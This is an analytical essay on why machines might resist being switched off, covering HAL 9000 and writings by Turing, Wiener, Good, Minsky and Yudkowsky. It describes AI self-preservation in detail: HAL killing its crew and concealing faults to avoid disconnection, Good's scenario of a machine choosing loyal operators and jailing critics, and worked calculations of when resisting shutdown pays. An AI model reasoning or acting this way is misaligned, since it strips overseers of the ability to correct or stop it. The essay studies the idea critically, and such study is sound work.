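HAL 9000 is the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a film directed by Stanley Kubrick, who wrote it with the British author Arthur C. Clarke. During the voyage to Jupiter, crew members David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake and three others are hibernating. HAL kills four of the five after it learns that Bowman and Poole may disconnect it. In Clarke's novel of the same title, published the same year, HAL has somewhat different reasons for resisting.

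In the film, the trouble starts when HAL reports that a part in the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts bring the part in and find nothing wrong with it. HAL puts the discrepancy down to human error. When Poole asks whether a 9000 series computer has ever made a mistake, HAL answers that the series has a perfect record, according to the dialogue in Shmoop's *2001*, a study guide. Bowman and Poole then shut themselves in a space pod, where HAL can't hear them, to discuss disconnecting it, but HAL reads their lips.

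According to Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?*, HAL goes on to kill Poole and the three sleeping astronauts, and then refuses to open the doors for Bowman, who is outside in a pod. Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock and disconnects HAL's higher functions one at a time. HAL pleads with him, becomes childlike, and ends by singing "Daisy", a song its instructor taught it.

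Kubrick consulted I. J. Good about computing and artificial intelligence, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Good, a British mathematician, had argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines. There is no evidence that he contributed to the film's plot, including HAL's resistance to disconnection. Kubrick seems to have wanted more modest help. In a memo of September 1965, which appears in BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'*, he asked a colleague to find someone who could advise on dialogue and jargon for the computer scenes.

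HAL was certainly a killer by August 1966, when Kubrick wrote to the same colleague to ask whether IBM, another of the film's consultants, knew this. Gizmodo's *Stanley Kubrick worried the psychotic HAL 9000 would offend IBM* reports that the company didn't mind, as long as the credits listed it as just one of many consultants. Kubrick was concerned about IBM's reaction, so his question is little help in explaining why HAL kills.

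### What HAL tells Bowman

When Bowman asks why the doors won't open, HAL replies, "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it." Bowman pretends not to understand. In the University of Illinois's online transcript, HAL then says it knows that Bowman and Poole were planning to disconnect it, and that it can't allow this to happen.

Together, these two lines come close to the shutdown argument. HAL has a goal, it expects disconnection to endanger that goal, and it controls the doors. It never explicitly says that it must stay on because the mission needs it, but the only threat to the mission it mentions is the plan to disconnect it.

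HAL gives a different impression while Bowman is disconnecting it. It tells him several times that its mind is going and that it can feel this, and it says "I'm afraid". Miller (2003) quotes the speech in *2001*, written for the film channel TCM. HAL had also said "I'm afraid" when it refused to open the doors, but only as a polite phrase.

HAL may not feel the fear it expresses. Shmoop suggests that HAL's makers could have programmed it to express fear to manipulate people. Earlier in the film, Bowman tells an interviewer that HAL acts as if it has genuine emotions because its makers wanted it to be easier to talk to. He adds that nobody can truthfully say whether the feelings are real.

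The circumstances make HAL's speech about the mission better evidence of its motive than its speech about fear. At the doors, HAL has nothing to gain by persuading Bowman, because it has locked him out and expects him to die there. When it says it is afraid, Bowman is pulling out its memory, and it can defend itself only by appealing to his pity. Still, we can't rule out fear as a motive for the killings. A frightened machine might well sound calm once it thought it had won, and it might prefer to give the mission as its reason.

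HAL could also have both motives, and its behaviour wouldn't show this while the mission was unfinished and nobody else could complete it.

Kubrick dropped a scene that bears on HAL's motive for resisting disconnection. Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick* reproduces part of a draft script with a second HAL. The first HAL pleads with Bowman, admits that it has done some bad things, and assures him of its enthusiasm for the mission. The second tells Bowman to ignore the first, saying that it has become dangerously unreliable and that he is right to disconnect it. If the second HAL could run the ship, the first had little reason to plead for the mission's sake. Its plea therefore counts against the idea that it wants to survive only to complete the mission, though audiences never saw this version of HAL.

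The film therefore clearly answers two of the four questions. HAL has a goal other than survival, and the story makes no claim about machines in general. Whether HAL's self-protection follows from its goal is less certain. Its words at the doors suggest that it does, but its words during the disconnection suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. The finished film leaves open whether HAL would stop protecting itself if the mission no longer needed it.

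### Death, for a mind that has never slept

Clarke states HAL's motives in the novel, which is good evidence of what he thought about HAL, but Kubrick may have thought something else. The novel and the film developed side by side, and neither is a record of the other. In his author's note to the sequel, *2010*, Clarke recalls that ideas passed in both directions and that he sometimes revised the manuscript after watching footage based on an earlier version of the story. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *2001* adds that Kubrick and the actors worked out on set much of the dialogue for the scenes aboard Discovery.

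The events differ too. In Clarke's *2001*, the ship goes to Saturn, and the order to disconnect HAL comes from Earth. Mission Control has two other HAL 9000s, and both agree that the antenna part is sound and that HAL was wrong to predict its failure. The chief programmer, Dr. Simonson, tells the astronauts that HAL seems to have a programming conflict, which they can resolve only by disconnecting it and switching to control from Earth. As he begins to read out the steps, the antenna swings away from Earth and his voice fades. HAL then announces that the part has failed, as it predicted.

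When Poole goes out to replace the part, HAL drives a pod into him. Bowman decides to wake the three hibernating astronauts, and HAL tries to talk him out of it, saying it can handle the mission by itself. Then it cites an instruction that the computer must take control when the crew are dead or incapacitated, and declares Bowman too upset to command. Bowman threatens to disconnect it. HAL says this would be a terrible mistake because it is much more capable than he is of supervising the ship, and then appears to give in. When Bowman starts to revive the first man, HAL opens the airlock and lets the air out of the ship.

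Clarke explains HAL's motives in a short chapter called "Need to Know". He begins by saying that all of HAL's powers had served a single end, and that carrying out its program was its only reason for existing. If we take this literally, HAL has one final goal, and any self-protection must derive from it.

When Clarke turns to the disconnection, however, he gives another reason. HAL would lose all its inputs and fall into an unconsciousness that it can't imagine. Clarke writes that for HAL "this was the equivalent of Death", because it had never slept and so didn't know that one could wake again. It therefore resolves to protect itself with every weapon it has. Clarke mentions the mission only afterwards, in a sentence that starts "And then", as something HAL will continue once it has dealt with the danger. In this passage, he presents HAL's self-protection as a response to the fear of death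 rather than a means of completing the mission.

HAL's pleas during the disconnection fit this reading. It mentions its enthusiasm for the mission, but it also talks about its years of experience and the irreplaceable effort that went into making it. It tells Bowman that he is destroying its mind and it will become childish, then nothing. One of the panels Bowman empties is labelled "EGO-REINFORCEMENT". Clarke doesn't explain the label, but it sounds like something a designer would install to give a machine a stake in its own existence.

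The designers also made HAL hard to switch off. It has six separately wired power systems and an armoured nuclear unit as a last resort. Cutting all of them would disable the ship as well, so Bowman has to leave the automatic systems running and remove only the parts that think. Like the precautions around Colossus, these safeguards protect the computer whether or not it wants to survive.

### What the secret explains

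HAL is also keeping a secret. Discovery's real purpose is connected with a black slab found on the Moon two years earlier, the first evidence of intelligent life beyond the Earth. HAL and the three hibernating men know this, but the planners didn't tell Bowman and Poole, who would be appearing on television during the first weeks of the flight.

Clarke writes that even concealing the truth gave HAL a sense of wrongness that we would call guilt in a human. HAL starts to make mistakes but cannot admit them. Mission Control monitors its performance over the radio link, which comes to trouble HAL like a conscience. HAL tries to break the link and hides the attempt even from itself. In the sequel, Clarke again traces the breakdown to the order to conceal the mission's purpose.

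HAL has no way to decide between conflicting instructions, and it reports a fault in a part that works. Asimov's robot Speedy has the same problem and runs in circles.

This explains the malfunction better than it explains the killings. Clarke calls the conflict a relatively minor problem and says HAL might have coped with it, as most people cope with their neuroses, if nobody had threatened to disconnect HAL. The secret leads to errors, which lead Mission Control to order the disconnection, and HAL kills because it fears being disconnected.

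Clarke writes that HAL will "remove the source of his frustrations", which suggests a more direct connection between the secret and the killings. With Bowman and Poole dead, HAL would have nobody left on board to deceive. That would give it a motive for murder other than self-protection, even if no one had meant to switch it off. But this motive can't explain why HAL kills the other three crew members, who already knew the secret.

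### If another computer could finish the mission

Most of the earlier stories don't mention a replacement for the machine, but Clarke's novel does. In its first message about a possible error, Mission Control says that it may have to disconnect HAL temporarily and transfer control to a computer on Earth. It says that the radio delay would cause problems, but that its studies show control from Earth would be perfectly satisfactory at this stage. HAL hears the message. Poole waits to see whether HAL will comment, but it doesn't.

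We can use the formula from the locked-door example to see how a HAL that cared only about the mission should respond. Suppose the mission is worth 100. HAL would complete it with probability 0.9, and the computers on Earth with probability 0.85, since they would learn of any emergency more than an hour late. If HAL is sure that the crew will disconnect it, preventing this is worth

100 × (0.9 − 0.85) = 5

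HAL has to weigh this against what the mission loses through its methods. Clarke describes the three hibernating men as Discovery's real payload, because they have trained for its true purpose. If arriving without them lowers the mission's value by 10, a HAL with no other motive should leave them alone and let its twins take over. If we add a fear of disconnection with a weight of 20, the reasons to resist rise from 5 to 25, and HAL kills them. These figures give the men's lives no value in themselves. If HAL cared about them at all, it would need a stronger fear to kill them.

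The gap between HAL and its twins may be even smaller than 5 points. Mission Control spoke of a temporary disconnection, and Saturn was still months away, so HAL could have been running again before the difficult part of the mission began.

But breaking the link with Earth changes the calculation, because the twins can't run the ship without it. By the time Bowman threatens to disconnect HAL, he is exhausted and the only person left to run the ship, and HAL is surely right that it would do the job better. If we put Bowman's chance of completing the mission at 0.5, keeping HAL on adds 40 percentage points, which would give HAL good reason to kill even if it felt no fear. This is probably the best case for a derived motive in the novel.

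Concern for the mission alone doesn't easily explain HAL's actions, because HAL created the emergency. When Bowman tries to steer the antenna back towards Earth, he notices what seems to be a spurious control signal throwing it off. After disconnecting HAL, he gets the dish working again within hours by pointing it by hand. If HAL had cared only about the mission, it could have stopped interfering and let the computers on Earth take over. Before he dies, Poole reflects that reaching Saturn would be in vain if they couldn't restore contact.

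HAL might have distrusted its replacements. It believes it is incapable of error, so it must think the two computers on Earth were wrong about the antenna, but they are the same model as HAL. If a 9000 can't make mistakes, the three computers can't disagree, and once they do, HAL has no obvious reason to assume that it is the reliable one.

The HAL of the novel would probably not have accepted disconnection just because another computer could finish the mission, since it knew about the other computers and still resisted. Explaining to it what sleep is might have worked better, because its fear rests on the false belief that it would never wake.

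On the four questions, the novel is further from Omohundro's argument than the film is. Clarke gives HAL an overriding goal, but he explains its resistance mainly by fear, which persists even when a replacement is available. His reasoning could apply to any conscious machine that had never been switched off, but he applies it only to HAL.

### Dennett's two defences

The philosopher Daniel Dennett considered whether HAL was to blame in *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (1997), a chapter in the essay collection *HAL's Legacy*. The MIT Press later put the chapter online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020), with an introduction by the book's editor, David Stork.

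Murder requires *mens rea*, a guilty mind. Dennett argues that this takes purposes and beliefs, but not feelings. He thinks Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996, already had purposes and beliefs about chess. To be morally responsible, an agent must also have beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. Deep Blue showed little sign of these, but HAL has them. For example, it notices that a situation is new to it, and complains that it can't put certain suspicions about the mission out of its mind.

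Dennett then looks for an excuse for HAL. HAL may have had something like an emotional breakdown, or its training may have left it unable to think for itself. The last excuses he considers concern HAL's self-protection, and they closely match the two motives.

Dennett considers whether HAL could claim self-defence. He calls the disconnection an assault that left HAL comatose, not an attempted murder, because Bowman removed the memory units without smashing them. But HAL may not have understood the difference, and Dennett suggests we might blame its trainers for not telling it that the coma was reversible. If HAL thought it was about to die, he says, that might be enough to justify defending itself.

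The other excuse is the mission. If HAL believed that its own coma would put the whole mission at risk, Dennett says, it faced the same dilemma as a person who has devoted their life to a mission and thinks nothing is more important. He adds that we can't be sure what grounds HAL had for this belief. Dennett is describing self-protection as a means to another goal, eleven years before *The Basic AI Drives*. But he offers it as one possible account of HAL, to help decide how much HAL is to blame, and doesn't claim that other machines would reason the same way.

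HAL's killings could be justified as self-defence or as a way to protect the mission. In Clarke's novel, two computers on Earth could do HAL's job. This is irrelevant to self-defence, because someone fighting for his life needn't show that he is irreplaceable, but it matters a great deal if HAL killed to protect the mission. Killing the three sleeping men is hard to justify on either ground. They weren't attacking HAL, although in the novel Bowman was waking them to help him. They were also the people best prepared for the mission.

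Dennett also gives a reason why engineers might build something like fear into a machine. He suggests that HAL's emotions could be states that redirect its attention and change its priorities, which would help it to make decisions quickly in a complicated world. Fear would then be useful to the designers in the same way as Dr. Gall's pain nerves in *R.U.R.*

In Dennett's view, Deep Blue could do without such states because chess is so limited. He quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who said of Deep Blue, "The machine has no fear." To have wider horizons, Dennett says, it would need far richer perception, ways of looking after itself in the world, and the ability to examine its own habits of thought. He doesn't suggest that it might then object to being switched off simply because it wanted to go on winning at chess.

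## Turing, Wiener and Good on switching a machine off

Some founders of computer science wrote about switching machines off decades before Dennett considered HAL's case. They wrote mostly about whether people could do it, and much less about why a machine might resist.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, raised the subject on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. In his talk, *Can digital computers think?* (Turing, 1951), he argued that a computer with the right program could behave like a brain. He also addressed people who oppose thinking machines simply because they dislike the idea. He said such a machine might be more intelligent than we are, and that even if we could keep it subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel greatly humbled as a species.

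Turing supposes here that switching the machines off works, so they stay subservient and only our pride suffers. He adds that pigs or rats could also overtake us in theory, but that the danger from machines is much closer and will probably come within a thousand years if it comes at all.

Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* takes these remarks as satire on people who feared the new computers, and reports that Turing called the prospect "remote". His full phrase in *Can Digital Computers Think?* was "remote but not astronomically remote", and he added that it could certainly give us anxiety. The remark about pigs may well be a joke, but he seems to have meant the warning. He gives no reason why a machine would protect its power supply.

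Turing (1951) was less confident that humans would keep control in another talk from about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, given on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He thought machines would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as described in Butler's *Erewhon*.

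Turing mentions death only to say that machines would escape it, which gives them more time to learn. He predicts a takeover because of what the machines could do, and he doesn't say what they would want. Butler's scholar, whom he cites for the takeover, had argued from people's growing dependence on machines.

In the same talk, Turing suggests teaching a machine rather as one teaches a child, using two keys that stand for pleasure and pain. The machine would come to treat other things as desirable because they had often accompanied pleasure. Turing doesn't draw this conclusion, but if such a machine could also plan ahead, it might work out that nobody can press its pleasure key while it is off. It would then have a motive to stay on, as a means of getting more pleasure.

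Turing does not explain how anyone would recognise a strategic moment for turning off the power. Nine years later, Norbert Wiener argued that people would usually recognise it too late.

### Wiener and the car that hits the wall

Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejects the belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people haven't put into it. He attributes this belief to the man in the street. People who hold it often conclude that a machine must always remain under human control.

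Wiener's main evidence comes from machines that learn to play games. Such a machine changes how it plays as it gains experience, so its designer may not know what it will do next. Wiener accepts that we may eventually be able to understand any machine. But working out what it is doing may take us much longer than it takes the machine to do it, and by then our criticism will be useless.

Wiener compares stopping a machine with stopping a car. By the time we have seen the danger and stopped the car, it may already have run into a wall. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels 45 metres before touching the brake. If the wall is 40 metres away, the car will hit it however good the brakes are, even though nothing in the car resists the driver.

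In Wiener's account, switching a machine off fails because people decide to do it too late. He therefore concludes that if we use a machine that acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. He imagines a machine that learns to conduct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring a victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice everything the country cares about, including national survival.

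Wiener's machine has a goal, which is the first step of the shutdown argument, and it pursues that goal single-mindedly. But Wiener gives it no interest in its own survival. Nothing in his example would stop it from choosing a victory in which enemy missiles destroyed it too, if that victory scored enough points.

Wiener comes closer to a conflict between machine and operator when he writes about slavery. A slave owner wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thinks complete intelligence and complete obedience can't go together. He supposes that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their less intelligent Roman masters. But a Greek slave had his own life to care about, and Wiener doesn't say what would take the place of that concern in a machine.

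The difference between Wiener's explanation and Omohundro's affects what we should do about the danger. Making a machine pause for a day after each action would deal with much of Wiener's problem, because its operators would have time to see what was going wrong. But it would not remove a motive for self-protection that derives from the machine's other goals. Omohundro's chess player has a reason to avoid being turned off even if it makes one move a week, and a machine with such a reason could use the pauses to plan.

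### Samuel's subsidiary intentions

Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher, had written a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. Wiener's claims about learning machines annoyed Samuel, and in September 1960 *Science* published his reply, which he called a refutation.

Samuel granted that machines can exceed their designers in some respects and be dangerous as a result. A car, for example, goes faster than its designer can run, and it kills people. But he insisted that a machine has no will and that, unless it malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that someone hasn't put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are those of its programmer, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer also supplied. He accepted that a program might one day change its own rules, or that one machine might design a better one, but only after people had told it how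 to proceed. He thought a complete gap would remain between carrying out human wishes and having a will of one's own, however far this process went.

Omohundro could accept almost all of this. A subsidiary intention that a machine derives from its programmer's intention is a subgoal, and the shutdown argument depends only on subgoals. Say a programmer gives a machine the goal of winning at draughts and a general rule to find and prevent anything that might stop it from winning. The machine will watch for its opponent's double jumps. If it also knows about the switch on the wall and can do something about it, it will apply the same rule and guard the switch, following the programmer's instructions exactly even though he never mentioned the switch.

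A draughts program that looks far enough ahead and chooses moves only by their effect on the final result will avoid losing a piece that it needs in order to win. It protects the piece only as a means to winning, and will sacrifice it when that wins the game. The shutdown argument applies the same reasoning to the machine that is playing.

Samuel was right about his own program, which had no information about its power supply and could only choose moves. His reply is also a good objection to stories in which a computer suddenly starts to dread death, since the dread would have to come from somewhere. But he offered it as reassurance about machines in general, and it isn't enough for that, because a machine with no will of its own could still resist its programmer while pursuing the programmer's stated intention.

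Turing had already dealt with part of Samuel's objection. In his radio talk he agreed that a machine does only what we order it to do, but denied that we must know the consequences of our orders. Someone who plants a seed, he said, doesn't need to understand how it germinates.

### Good's selfish machines

I. J. Good, who worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, wrote about control of intelligent machines for more than twenty years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that a sufficiently good machine could design an even better one, which would set off an "explosion", and that people would no longer have to work. He wrote that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of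 serving human beings".

That aim wouldn't preserve people's ability to switch the machine off. Asimov had given his four Machines nearly the same aim nine years earlier, and according to Susan Calvin, it was why they protected themselves. Good doesn't mention this possibility in his remark about the aim.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, comes nearer to the subject. He imagines machines that advise governments on politics and economics, and says that they must be properly "motivated". Some people would object that a machine can't have motives because it feels no pleasure or pain. Good replies that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that machines might be able to feel after all. The missile is a good example for Omohundro's purposes too, because it pursues a goal and nobody supposes that it has an instinct to live. (A missile also shows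 how little a goal need involve survival, since it reaches its goal by blowing itself up.)

Good then considers a machine that people ask to design its own replacement. He says a selfish machine might not want to do this, and proposes letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The word "selfish" suggests built-in self-protection, and the formula from the locked-door example supports this. Suppose a task is worth 100 points, and the old machine would complete it with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.95. Stepping aside then raises the task's expected value from 90 to 95, so the old machine will refuse only if some other motive, such as a built-in dislike of being replaced, outweighs those 5 points. A machine that cared only about the task might still refuse if it suspected that the new machine would have a different goal, but Good doesn't mention that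 possibility.

Elsewhere in the same essay, Good expects machines to give up their separate existence quite readily. If America and Russia each build one, he writes, the two will presumably meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into a single machine. Good wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations, and guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In Jones's novel, published four years after the essay, the American and Soviet machines Colossus and Guardian begin to communicate and then take control of the world.

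Good opens his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by declaring that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defines it as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. People would never need to invent anything else after the first one, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

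Gizmodo points out that people who quote this passage often leave out the condition about docility. The condition is strange because Good expects to learn how to control the machine by asking the machine. If it had any reason to avoid being switched off, whether selfish or derived from its other goals, it would have the same reason to give bad advice about how to switch it off. We could trust its answer only if it were already docile, and Good doesn't say here how to make it so.

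Good says that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously, and recalls a story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it didn't want to lose its job. He thinks, as he did in 1962, that the machine could avoid this by improving itself gradually. The story can't be *2001* or *Colossus*, which came out later, because he finished revising the paper in May 1964, according to his note reproduced in *Good 1964*, a blog post about the paper.

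Good's machine fears for its job, but this does not show that it has a goal other than survival. It is trying to keep its position. If it only wanted the job done, it would be reassured that a more capable machine could take over.

Good may have expected the first ultraintelligent machine to resemble people in other ways, since he writes that man will probably construct it "in his own image". Engineers who modelled a machine closely on the human brain might unintentionally give it a human dislike of dying, which would be another way of building in self-protection. Good does not draw this conclusion from the phrase.

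### Who would hold the switch?

The American mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (reproduced by The Decoder) that Good "does not pursue" the "most disturbing consequences" of his argument about the intelligence explosion. This is a fair comment on Good's 1965 paper, but in 1970, two years after *2001*, the film on which he had advised Kubrick, Good did pursue one of those consequences.

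Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, sorted computers into thirteen generations, the last five of which had yet to arrive. He thought that people should set up an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, and hoped that they would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. One safeguard that some people had already suggested was to be ready to cut off the machine's power. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes at length, Good explains why this might fail:

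1. The machine recommends who should operate it. It advises paying these people well, and picks older men who won't worry about losing their jobs.
2. It replaces the operators with robots, "in order to make sure that it is not switched off".
3. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", after the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.
4. If necessary, it later has them imprisoned or executed.

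Well-paid operators have a reason to keep the machine running, and men close to retirement have less reason to object when it proposes to replace them with robots. The machine doesn't need to break any rules in this first step. It only gives advice about staff, and in 1962 Good had wanted machines to give political and economic advice. He had also supposed that ordinary robots would probably have their "brains" inside the main machines. If the robot operators are of this kind, the machine ends up controlling its own switch.

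Good fills in the fourth step of the shutdown argument, which requires that the machine can do something to make a switch-off less likely, by showing how easily it could resist. The number of points it loses by resisting also matters. In the locked-door example, locking the door lost the machine 2 points, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of a switch-off was above about 2.2 percent. Suppose that a biased staff recommendation, such as recommending Mr Jones for the night shift, loses it 0.1 points and removes the danger just as completely. That is worthwhile if the chance is above about 0.11 percent, or one in 900. A machine with a very weak reason to stay on might therefore never barricade a door but could still bias its staff recommendations.

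Good also includes the second step of the argument, since his machine foresees that its operators might switch it off. He doesn't explain why it would want to prevent this. He says five times what the machine "could" do, but the only goal he gives it is to make sure nobody switches it off.

Good's account can be completed in at least three ways. The machine may want to keep running, in which case its self-protection is built in, as it was in the selfish machine of 1962. Or it may want to rule. Good is answering people who proposed the switch as a way to prevent the machine from taking over, so he may be assuming that it is already trying to do so. Such a machine would have a good reason to deal with anyone who could switch it off. Its self-protection would then derive from its wish to rule, but Good doesn't explain where that wish comes from.

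Omohundro would complete the account with an ordinary goal. Suppose a machine that runs the health service has the aim Good recommended in 1959, serving human beings. It predicts that more people will die if the Luddites switch it off, so it recommends friendly operators, and then robots. It would count imprisoning its opponents as a harm, though perhaps a smaller one than closing the hospitals. Good had already published the ideas used in each part of this reasoning, but he doesn't put them together in the passage.

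Good concludes that people should try to watch what motivates the machines, "just as we should with politicians". The comparison fits all three accounts, since a politician may want office because he enjoys it or because he wants to build schools, and in either case he would like to win the next election.

An inspector who took Good's advice would need to know whether machines resist being switched off only because they want to live or to rule, or whether an ordinary goal is enough. In the first case, the inspector can look for those wishes and approve a machine that lacks them. In the second, the inspector could find only a sincere wish to cure disease, and the machine might still be choosing its own operators. Good treats a machine's motivation as something that can be good or bad, and Omohundro's claim applies to both kinds.

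Muehlhauser credits Good's 1970 paper with the point that a superintelligent machine might outwit people who tried to switch it off. He rightly distinguishes this from the idea of survival as a subgoal, which he does not credit to the paper. Still, Good describes resistance to being switched off in more practical detail than Turing or Wiener, and he sees that an off switch is no substitute for getting the machine's goals right.

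Good later became more pessimistic. According to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013), he wrote in 1998 that "survival" in the first sentence of his 1965 paper should probably be "extinction". He thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. If so, people might leave a machine on even if it did nothing to stop them from switching it off, because no country would want to be the first to turn off its own.

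### Ethical machines and careless wishes

Muehlhauser and Salamon's (2012) list of earlier discussions of the subject includes a 1982 paper by Good and a 1984 essay by Marvin Minsky, an American pioneer of artificial intelligence.

Good's "Ethical Machines" discusses how a machine could learn to behave well. He imagined giving it many examples of conduct that people call ethical, together with discussions of ethics, and letting it work out one or more consistent theories. Philosophers had failed to settle the main questions in 2,500 years, so he thought we might have to build an ultraintelligent machine and then ask it for the answers. He considered its ability to answer them a reason not to fear it.

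This has the same weakness as the condition about docility, because Good again relies on the machine to solve the problem that makes it dangerous. A machine could also work out a theory of ethics without acting on it, and even one that did act on its theory might conclude that it could do more good if it stayed switched on. In "Ethical Machines", Good therefore comes no closer to deriving self-protection from a goal, though he does describe the kind of well-meaning machine for which the derivation would matter most.

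Minsky wrote his essay as an afterword to Vinge's novella *True Names*. He expected people to increasingly program computers by stating a goal and leaving the machine to find the means. He warned that giving a servant a wider choice of means exposes us to more accidents, and that we might not notice a misunderstanding until it was too late to turn back. Like Wiener, he illustrated this with "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and "The Monkey's Paw", stories in which magic carries out a wish with awful results.

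A machine could discover in the same way that staying switched on helps it reach its goals, so the shutdown argument is a special case of Minsky's warning, though he doesn't single it out. He says the greatest risk will come from programs that pursue goals and also make themselves more powerful. He thought the slightest accident of careless design could lead such machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

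Minsky gives four examples from fiction. The machines in "With Folded Hands" want to protect us from ourselves, and Colossus wants to protect us from an enemy we haven't noticed. HAL considers people inadequate for the mission they gave it. The Mailman, the villain of *True Names*, he says simply has motives of its own.

Minsky's reading of HAL is the closest of the four to derived self-protection. If HAL thinks the crew can't be trusted with the mission, the mission gives it a reason to keep them from disconnecting it. But Minsky is explaining why machines might override people, and he gives a separate explanation for each machine. He also blames careless design, whereas Omohundro thought even careful designers would have the same problem unless they specifically guarded against it.

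Vinge's story explains the Mailman more fully than Minsky does. The Mailman turns out to be a security program that government researchers designed to grow inside computer networks and protect them, and it kept running after their project ended. Continuing to run and becoming more powerful would obviously help a program do that job, so it would need no motives beyond the ones its designers gave it.

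## The Singularity Institute's case against a survival instinct in AI

Arthur Samuel denied that a machine could have a will of its own, but he didn't explain why people have one. About forty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, offered an explanation in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He argues that people put themselves first because evolution made them that way, and that an AI won't do so unless something in its making has the same effect.

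The Institute published Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, which is nearly as long as a book, on 15 June 2001. He had released a draft that April with a message, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001), in which he recalled planning a small paper. It took him eight months and grew to more than twice the length of the rest of the work it was meant to be part of. Friendly AI is his term for AI that benefits people and doesn't harm them. In his proposed design, Friendliness is the machine's only final goal, and all its other goals are subgoals.

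Yudkowsky's fourth chapter, "Beyond Anthropomorphism", is about the habit of assuming that an AI will think like a person. He says we do this automatically, because evolution gave our ancestors instincts for dealing with other minds, and the only intelligent minds they met were human. But an instinct has many parts that must work together, and natural selection took millions of years to assemble them. He says an instinct is no more likely to appear in a program by itself than pizzas are to start growing on palm trees.

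### Punching back

His longest example is revenge rather than survival, because he finds revenge easier to explain, but he says the same reasoning applies to the general case.

A person who was punched in the nose would get angry and hit back without stopping to think. A young AI that was punched might conclude only that it should not stand there next time. If it knew more about people, it would realise that the attacker had meant to hit it, and it might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason. Hitting back would not be an obvious idea, since the AI would gain nothing from a human's injury in itself.

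The AI could still work out a case for hitting back:

1. People who see it hit back will expect it to do so again.
2. This makes them less likely to punch it.
3. Fewer punches mean less damage, which helps it to achieve its goal.

Yudkowsky calls this a retaliation logic. A retaliation instinct produces the same punch without the reasoning.

Evolution could give our ancestors only the instinct to hit back, which they had long before any of them could reason about why it helped. As far as Yudkowsky knows, genes don't store explanations. Part of a reflex can also be useful by itself, whereas half an explanation would have helped nobody.

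He illustrates this with an imaginary creature that benefits from turning every number it meets into 67. One mutation makes it add 4 to 63, another makes it add 5 to 62, and each is useful straight away. A creature that could subtract would need only one mechanism for all numbers, but natural selection doesn't favor mutations for their future usefulness. The creature with separate reflexes may add 8 when it meets 61, because it hasn't yet evolved the right reflex. If the best number changes to 68, it has to evolve every reflex again, while a creature that could subtract would only need a new target.

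People kept telling Yudkowsky that a clever AI would give itself reflex-like instincts because they are more efficient than planning. He replies that speed matters much more to humans, whose neurons fire about 200 times a second, too slowly to reason in the middle of a fight. A processor running at two billion cycles a second can repeat a familiar chain of reasoning in almost no time, and he guesses that an instinct would be only 0.01 to 1 percent faster. An instinct to retaliate would also sometimes make the AI hit back when doing so damaged its goals. The AI would use its current goals to judge whether to add the instinct, so it would almost certainly decide against it.

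We can apply the same reasoning to self-protection, using invented numbers. Suppose a machine expects 1,000 threats to its operation, and protecting itself by reflex instead of thinking would save 0.01 points each time, or 10 points altogether. In 20 of these cases, an equally good successor is ready to take over, so the machine would lose 2 points each time it protected itself. The reflex would then save 10 points but lose 40, so the machine does better to think each time. With only four such cases, the reflex would lose 8 points and be worth having.

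Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore depends on thinking taking little time and computation, and on the exceptions being common or serious enough to matter. An AI might sensibly install a reflex against something as sudden as a power surge.

### Something added to a mind

A survival instinct is part of what Yudkowsky calls an observer-centred goal system, a set of goals that revolves around the welfare of whoever has them. People have such a system because natural selection acts mainly on individuals. Our goals have much the same structure, except that each person's goals centre on their own welfare.

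He describes this centre as "something that's added, not something that's taken away". An AI without it never had any selfishness to overcome, unlike a saint. If you point at a young AI and say "Look at that!", he writes, it will turn round to see what is behind it. If you ask about its own welfare, it will answer, "The welfare of what?" An older AI would understand the question but be no more persuaded by it.

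The AI would still take an interest in its own parts, since it could serve people better by improving its code. Yudkowsky compares this to how he regards his computer, which is useful for many of his purposes but whose welfare he doesn't value for its own sake.

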